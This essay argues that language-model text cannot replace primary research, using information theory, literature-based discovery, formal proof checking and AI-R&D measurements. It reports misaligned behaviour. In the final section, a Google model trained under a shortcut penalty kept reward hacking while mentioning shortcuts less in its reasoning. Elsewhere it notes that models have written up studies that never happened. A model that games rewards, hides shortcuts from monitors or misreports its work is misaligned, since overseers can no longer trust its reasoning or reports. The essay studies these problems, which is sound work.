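Carlsmith is hopeful too, despite his worries. He thinks AI systems are already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and that experiments could improve people's ability to evaluate them. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion added that companies will want AI systems to think well about concepts because ordinary science needs it.

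The same commenter also raised a harder problem, which is that users can usually check a model's claim that an argument is missing something, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that other fields have similar problems, which companies have strong reasons to solve. That may be right about future systems, but it doesn't help someone using a model today. A specific objection from a model is worth investigating, but a model's report that it found no serious flaws is only weak evidence that there aren't any.

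### Effects on the user

Someone who has answered ten objections from a model may feel that they have considered every objection, when they have considered only the ones the model readily produces. Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do, or have explored more possibilities than they have. Scientists may also treat a tool as objective when it reflects particular points of view. The argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how often these mistakes happen.

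In the AAAI survey, only 13.8% of reviewers and senior committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. This suggests limited reliance on the AI reviews, although people may not notice what influences them. In written comments, some respondents worried that relying on AI reviews would weaken reviewers' skills over time. The survey couldn't test this because it covered one conference and didn't measure anyone's skill.

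People can also learn from using a tool. In the Farsight experiment, participants working without help listed more possible harms after using the tool than before. But the session was short, and listing harms is easier than judging an argument. A more relevant test would have two groups prepare to defend the same argument, one with a model's criticism and one without, and then have an expert question both groups while neither can use the model.

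## Why model output does not replace primary research

A researcher can brainstorm risks with a language model, map them, attach probabilities and collect objections without anyone making a new observation. For disputes that no test can settle, argument may be all that anyone has. But for claims about what happens in the world, such output can't take the place of primary research, and the reason has three premises:

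1. A language model computes its answer from its training text and the prompt.
2. An empirical claim, meaning a claim about what happens in the world, needs evidence that bears on it.
3. Restating evidence does not add to it.

It follows that a model's answer can't support an empirical claim better than the text behind it does.

The first premise covers retrieval, because fetched documents go into the prompt. "Training text" must also include the example answers and rankings that developers use in instruction training. Random token selection makes answers vary but adds no information about the world.

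Evidence bears on a claim if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. For example, dated records of safety tests bear on whether competition shortens testing, because they would look different if companies under pressure tested for as long as before. A language model could write the same fluent paragraph whether or not competition shortens testing, unless its training text or prompt included information from such records.

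Ten photocopies of a thermometer reading don't make the temperature any more certain. If Kauk is right that the 241 models, whose median estimate of existential risk was 10%, were probably reflecting their training text, then the number of models adds no evidence beyond what that text contains. A model's answer can also be worse than its sources, for example when it includes fabricated references.

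### The data-processing inequality

A theorem from information theory makes the argument more exact. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A on average. The unit is the bit, and the result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. Let W be the state of the world, D all the documents that the model draws on, and Y its answer. If W affects D, and only D affects Y (apart from random noise unrelated to W), the three form a chain:

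W → D → Y

The data-processing inequality is then:

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; D)

In words, the answer can't contain more information about the world than the documents do. The proof is short, because there are two equivalent ways to break down the information that D and Y together carry about W:

I(W; D) + I(W; Y | D) = I(W; Y) + I(W; D | Y)

The second term is the information about W that the answer adds for someone who already has the documents, which is zero in a chain like this one. The last term is what the documents add for someone who already has the answer, and it can't be negative. So I(W; D) is at least as large as I(W; Y), and the two are equal only if the answer keeps everything in the documents that bears on W.

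Suppose a survey on whether competition shortens testing gets the right answer 80% of the time, and a model summarising the survey reports its finding correctly 90% of the time. The summary is then right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. The second term covers cases where the survey is wrong and the model misreports it, making the summary right by accident.

| What the reader has | Information about the world, in bits |
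|---|---|
| One summary of the survey | 0.17 |
| The survey | 0.28 |
| A thousand summaries of the same survey | 0.28 at most |
| Two independent surveys of the same quality | 0.46 |

If the thousand summaries make unrelated mistakes, the reader can use them to work out what the survey found. But the reader still has only one survey, which has an 80% chance of being right. A second survey that agrees with the first raises that chance to 94%.

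The limit depends on what the documents contain, which is usually much more than the user knows, so someone who hasn't read the survey can still learn from a summary of it. The limit also applies only when the documents are the answer's sole source of information about the world. If a user generates 100 answers and keeps the one that matches a company's unpublished test records, that answer may contain more information than the documents did, but the extra information comes from the records.

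The theorem also does not account for the effort of thinking. In the theorem, anything the documents imply counts as already present in them, even if no reader has worked it out.

### A link that nobody had noticed

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a treatment hypothesis by reading medical papers. In Raynaud's syndrome, spasms in small arteries reduce blood flow to the fingers or other parts of the body, typically in the cold. Some papers reported that people with the condition tended to have thicker blood, with platelets that clumped more easily. Papers on diet reported that fish oil had the opposite effects. Swanson noticed that nobody had put these findings together, and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He called this kind of connection "undiscovered public knowledge".

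Researchers using Swanson's method, later known as literature-based discovery, look for a middle term. If one literature links A to B and another links B to C, a link between A and C is worth investigating. Language models are well suited to suggesting such links because their training text covers many fields. For example, suppose hospital studies report that nurses respond less to alarms that are nearly always false, and papers on AI agents describe monitors that raise many false alarms. A model could suggest that the people who review the monitors' alarms will start to miss the serious ones.

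This is a good objection to the idea that work on existing text can only repeat what people already know. It is consistent with the inequality, since the information was in the papers. But the hypothesis was new, and a model that produced one like it would make a contribution.

Swanson's reasoning could not show that fish oil works against Raynaud's. Thicker blood might be a result of the disease instead of a cause, or the effect of fish oil might be too small to matter. In a small double-blind trial published in 1989, 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in people who had Raynaud's on its own but not in those who had it as a result of another disease, a distinction that Swanson's reasoning had not supplied.

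Testing also becomes the bottleneck when software can produce links with little effort. Pairing 1,000 substances with 1,000 diseases gives a million pairs. If a model finds a plausible middle term for just 1% of them, researchers have 10,000 hypotheses to choose from, and most patients would gain nothing from the list until a trial had tested the right one.

### A proof that a computer can check

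In mathematics, reasoning alone can even settle a question. The second premise applies only to empirical claims, and the inequality doesn't help either, because both sides are zero. Given the usual axioms, a theorem holds in every possible state of the world, so there is no uncertainty about W for the documents to reduce. A mathematician with an unproved conjecture lacks a derivation, which computation can supply.

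In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers have a real part of one half. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the search towards particular approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He said that Claude far outpaced him towards the end, and that he did not yet understand every argument in the proof.

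A long argument that its human author doesn't fully understand is normally a poor reason to believe its conclusion, but Alpöge released this one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof runs to 17 million lines in 175,187 files. On the day of the announcement, IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) pointed out that the files' existence did not show that they stated and proved the intended theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified the proof the next day.

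| Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow | Lean compiled all the files |
| The files prove a different theorem | Two independent tools compared the final statement with the library's own version of the hypothesis |
| The proof assumes something unproved | The reviewers confirmed that it used no extra assumptions |
| Lean itself has a fault | Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof |
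| Code in the files interferes with the checkers | The reviewers ran the checkers on an inert copy |

Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

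None of this requires anyone to trust Claude or Alpöge, or to understand the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands it. Explaining why the hypothesis is true is a separate job, and mathematicians have started trying to turn the code into shorter arguments that people can follow.

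Mathematicians now treat checked and unchecked arguments differently. In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on the equations of fluid flow, made three results public after Lean verified them. He held back a fourth because its verification had not finished, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported. The fourth may have been just as good, but he didn't yet have the same grounds for announcing it.

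Only part of the work on AI risk can use formal proof checking. Suppose a model proves that a monitoring system will miss fewer than 1% of an AI agent's attempts at sabotage if the monitor's errors are independent. Lean can check the proof, but someone has to observe the monitor to find out whether its errors are independent. They also have to decide whether the mathematical definition of "sabotage" covers the behaviour they are worried about.

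### When the model runs the experiment

The first premise allows a model to take in new evidence. An agent can write code, run an experiment and put the results in its own prompt. If E is the result of the experiment, it adds I(W; E | D) of information for someone who already has the documents, which can be greater than zero. In the earlier table, the second survey added 0.18 bits in this way.

AI companies already delegate a great deal of research to AI. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work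 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, which means it did large parts of a task under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how Anthropic made the estimate. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records for July, including Slack messages, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much they used AI, and a separate Claude model assigned each one a level on the scale.

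This exercise was primary research, since it produced a new measurement from records that nobody had coded. A model from the same family also judged Claude's contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. If outsiders coded a sample of the tasks, comparing their coding with the model's would show how much the result depends on the judge.

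A model could lead 26% of the work and still produce a smaller share of the discoveries, because much of AI development is engineering. It could lead many routine tasks while people make most of the decisions about what to study. There are signs that models are improving at those decisions too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

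Outside evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research overall is limited. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Google assessed its own work in *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly speeding up the whole process.

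Language models take part in primary research when they run experiments or develop proofs that a computer can check. Unchecked text therefore cannot replace primary research, whether a machine or a person wrote it. A professor's essay about competition and testing has the same weakness if it contains no observations. An agent's report of an experiment also needs checking, because language models have sometimes written up studies that never took place. Readers need the code, logs and raw data to confirm that the experiment happened and that the report describes it correctly.

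### Rating ideas before and after testing them

Two linked studies show how much an experiment can change experts' opinion of an idea. In the earlier one, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University compared research ideas from human experts with ideas from a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ideas were about language models and covered seven topics, including bias, factual accuracy and safety. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model was part of a system that retrieved papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Expert reviewers, who didn't know the source of each idea, judged the model's ideas to be significantly more novel.

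In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether this advantage would last. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas. The table shows the average scores out of 10 for these 43 ideas.

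| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but with only 43 ideas the difference could have been chance. (Some of the differences are significant if every review counts as a separate observation, but the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent.) The more reliable finding is that scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones on every measure. Reviewers had expected the model's methods to work well, and the results were disappointing.

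Differences in effort may explain part of the drop. The people testing human ideas spent an average of 113 hours on them, compared with 94 hours for the model's ideas. However, reviewers gave both sets of projects almost the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models may produce better ideas.

Scores given before the experiments were a poor guide to scores given afterwards, and this finding depends less on the choice of model. The correlation was weak in most cases, and for excitement about the model's ideas it was moderately negative, so the ideas that had sounded most exciting tended to do worse. Si and colleagues found that once reviewers could see results, they considered more factors and noticed weaknesses they had missed in the written proposals. These reviewers were experts in the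 subject, and the ideas were meant to be testable within three months. Someone choosing among brainstormed risks from advanced AI has a harder job and no results to correct the first impression.

### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

A finding from Google shows how an experiment can distinguish between plausible predictions. Developers often read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. One common kind is reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score in training, such as writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Penalising a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning might seem a sensible way to discourage it from taking them.

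*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's longer safety report.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
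| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

With the penalty, the solutions showed more signs of shortcuts, but the reasoning mentioned fewer of them. Someone who looked only at the first row would have missed this and concluded that the penalty was working. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. This estimate is rough because the features are only signs of shortcuts.

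Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty could not depend on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the affected run. But the affected run was small and was not part of any model Google released, so the same penalty could have a larger or smaller effect elsewhere.

Brainstorming with a language model could have produced the right hypothesis. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls it an "obvious danger" that training directly on a model's reasoning will make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. A language model asked what might go wrong with the penalty would probably list this risk too, because people have written about it. It could also have proposed the comparison run and suggested counting unmentioned shortcuts instead of words. This advice would have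 been valuable to a team about to measure the wrong thing.

The same brainstorm could just as easily have produced the prediction that the model would take fewer shortcuts, or that the penalty would be too weak to matter. The second was a serious possibility, since Mowshowitz thinks that, in practice, training pressures of the kind Google warns about have not been strong enough to damage monitoring much. Generating more answers would have shown which prediction language models make most often, but not what this penalty did to this model. Any answer that included the figure of 36.4% would have been a lucky guess. To establish that figure, someone had to compare the model's solutions with the accompanying reasoning. A language model could have done that too, if given both.
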